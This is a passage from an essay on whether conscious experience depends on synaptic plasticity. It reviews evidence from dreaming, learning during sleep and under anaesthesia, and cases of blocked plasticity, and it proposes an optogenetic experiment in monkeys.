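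People dream in this condition. People woken from rapid eye movement (REM) sleep report a dream about 80% of the time. These reports come after the dream and have the usual weakness of later evidence, but some dreamers can report while they are still asleep. In 2021 Karen Konkoly and colleagues asked simple questions, such as what eight minus six makes, to people who knew they were dreaming and could signal with their eyes or face. The sleepers answered correctly in 18% of 158 attempts. Most of the other attempts got no answer, and wrong answers were rare.

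An earlier experiment showed that the markers of plasticity can be low even when an animal is awake. The locus coeruleus is a small group of neurons that supplies much of the brain with noradrenaline, a chemical that helps synapses change. In 1996 Cirelli, Tononi and Maria Pompeiano damaged it on one side of rats' brains. When the rats were awake, the markers on that side stayed about as low as in sleep, but electrical activity looked equally typical of waking on both sides. It would be odd if that half of the brain had stopped contributing to the rats' experience while its electrical activity remained normal.

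The markers fell without reaching zero, and they measure only the lasting strengthening of synapses, not their weakening, which is also plasticity. People can also learn while asleep. *Cross‐Night Modulation of Change Detection ERPs to Foreign Speech Sound Features* cites experiments in which sleeping adults learned to associate tones with odours and words with meanings. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes recordings from 1,415 neurons in patients who had learned a story. In deep sleep, neurons that represented people or things in the story became active together again, at intervals suited to changing synapses.

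The evidence from sleep therefore makes it less likely that vivid experience requires as much lasting plasticity as the brain has when awake. Short-term plasticity continues almost unchanged during sleep, since every pulse that reaches a synapse still uses up transmitter.

### Learning without consciousness

Connections can also change when a person seems to have no relevant experience. Such cases can help show whether these changes are enough for experience, but not whether experience requires them.

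In 2001, Takeo Watanabe and colleagues had people identify letters in the middle of a screen while dots moved around them. Only 5% of the dots moved in a consistent direction, and people could not tell which direction it was. After many sessions, they were better at detecting more obvious movement in that direction. In 2009, Aaron Seitz and colleagues found a similar result with patterns they made invisible by flashing other images to the opposite eye. People who had gone without food and water got better at recognising the pattern that had appeared with drops of water.

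It is hard to prove that somebody saw nothing. In 2016, Miguel Vadillo and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of another kind of supposedly unconscious learning, in which people find a target faster when its surroundings repeat. Most of the awareness tests in these studies had found no significant sign that participants recognised the repeated surroundings. But each test was small, and the combined results showed that people recognised them slightly better than chance. The review does not refute the experiments with dots and hidden patterns, which used different methods, but it gives a reason to doubt any claim of unconscious learning that relies on a short test of awareness.

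Anaesthesia seems to offer a clearer case. Early claims that patients could remember what was said during surgery were unreliable. In a 1965 study, an anaesthetist pretended during surgery that the patient was turning blue. A month later, under hypnosis, four of the ten patients repeated his words almost exactly and four more vaguely remembered somebody talking. *Unconscious knowledge* points out that hypnosis is a poor way to test memory.

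Recent recordings of neurons provide evidence that doesn't depend on patients' answers. In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, Vigi Katlowitz, Sameer Sheth, Benjamin Hayden and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus of people under propofol. Nautilus' *Your Brain Can Learn Things When You’re Unconscious* (2026) says that all seven patients were having epilepsy surgery and that the surgeons were about to remove the tissue anyway. Three of them heard a repeated tone with an occasional different one. Over ten minutes, their neurons became better at distinguishing the unusual tones.

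The other four patients heard a podcast. Their neurons responded differently to nouns, verbs and other kinds of word, at a rate similar to that in awake patients. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain*, the activity could also help predict the next words. The researchers conclude that understanding and predicting language do not require consciousness, which may depend on coordination across many brain regions.

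The first experiment matters most here because it involved a change over time. But the researchers measured firing, not synapses. Ten minutes is long enough for long-term potentiation, but neurons could also have responded differently because of a shorter-lived change or because the depth of anaesthesia drifted. The patients may also have been experiencing something. Some people dream under propofol, and dreaming patients could have been conscious but unaware of the tones.

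Animal studies provide more direct evidence of changes in cells. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Propofol General Anesthesia on Olfactory Relearning*, exposed anaesthetised rats to a new smell. A gene that becomes active during learning switched on as usual, and the rats were later worse at learning the same smell while awake. *Olfactory bulb encoding during learning under anesthesia* reports that chemistry and activity in the brain's first area for smell changed in broadly the same way as in conscious learning. But anaesthetics also interfere with plasticity. Yang, Chini and colleagues (2021), in *Anesthetics fragment hippocampal network activity, alter spine dynamics, and affect memory consolidation*, found that they disturb the growth and loss of dendritic spines in mice.

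The hippocampus may learn such patterns automatically, whatever the person's condition. *Direct brain recordings reveal implicit encoding of structure in random auditory streams* found that the hippocampus tracked how likely one tone was to follow another in awake people who were listening passively. *Clinical Diagnostic and Prognostic Value of Residual Language Learning Ability* reports that minimally conscious patients' brains followed new words more closely as the patients learned them, and uses this as evidence about their consciousness. If an anaesthetised hippocampus can learn too, doctors who look for consciousness in patients with severe brain injuries need to know which kinds of learning happen only in conscious people.

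Askenasy and Lehmann say that in irreversible coma, consciousness is completely lost and plasticity is mostly lost. This seems to favour the objector, but such severe damage also destroys neurons and their activity, so we cannot tell which loss removed the experience.

### What nobody has switched off

| Case | What it stops or weakens | What can still change | Signs of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
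| Amnesia from damage to the hippocampus | Lasting memories of events | Skills, some knowledge, synapses elsewhere | People describe it at the time |
| Ketamine | Much of the long-term potentiation that needs NMDA receptors | Synapses that strengthen in other ways | People often describe dreams later |
| Midazolam in small doses | Lasting memories of the period | Most other connections | People talk at the time |
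| Altered CaMKII in mice | Long-term potentiation in CA1 | Long-term potentiation elsewhere | Waking behaviour |
| Blocked protein production in rats | Late long-term potentiation in one region | Early long-term potentiation | Waking behaviour |
| No synaptotagmin 7 in mice | Facilitation at several kinds of synapse | Depression and long-term potentiation | Waking behaviour |
| Dreaming | Much lasting strengthening | Synapses that weaken, some new learning | Some dreamers signal at the time |

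Together, these cases are good evidence that people can have experiences without forming lasting memories, and fairly good evidence that no single mechanism of long-term plasticity is essential to experience. But short-term synaptic depression continues in all of them, so they provide very little evidence about whether an experience could occur if synapses stopped making the small adjustments that follow each pulse.

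Testing this would require a tool that does not exist yet. Removing synaptotagmin 7 before birth gives the brain a lifetime to adapt, and synaptic depression is hard to prevent because it comes from using up transmitter. One suitable tool would be a light-activated protein that kept each synapse releasing the same amount of transmitter per pulse for 200 milliseconds. Researchers could put it in the visual cortex of monkeys.

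Monkeys can give something like a report of what they see. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig studied monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could accurately touch a target on their blind side, but when they could also signal that no target had appeared, they did that instead. They seemed to have the monkey equivalent of blindsight. Researchers can therefore measure both whether a monkey can locate a target and whether it treats the target as seen.

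The experiment could go as follows:

1. On each trial, a faint target appears briefly in one of four places, or no target appears.
2. On half the trials, light holds the synapses in the visual cortex steady for 200 milliseconds from the moment the target is due.
3. The monkey immediately touches the target's position or presses a button for "no target". In separate sessions without the button, it has to guess a position.
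4. The researchers record the neurons' firing throughout. They repeat the test with a dimmer target and normal synapses, choosing a brightness that weakens the firing by the same amount.

If the monkeys reported the target as usual while their synapses were steady, visual experience would probably not require rapid changes in the visual cortex. Researchers could then extend the method to other regions. If the monkeys could still guess the position but pressed "no target", and the dimmer target didn't have the same effect, the objector would have much better evidence than any available now.

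Even that result would leave two explanations. The steady synapses might have removed the experience directly, or by disrupting the timing or pattern of firing that it depends on. To test which is right, the researchers could keep the synapses steady and use electrodes to restore the normal firing. If they restored it only roughly and the monkeys began to report the target again, this would suggest that the disrupted firing had caused the loss. If they restored it perfectly, the rest of the brain would receive its usual signals, and the monkeys would report the target whether they experienced it or not. The same is true of the woman watching the bus, so no report from her or from a monkey could show that experience requires changing connections even when all the firing is the same.
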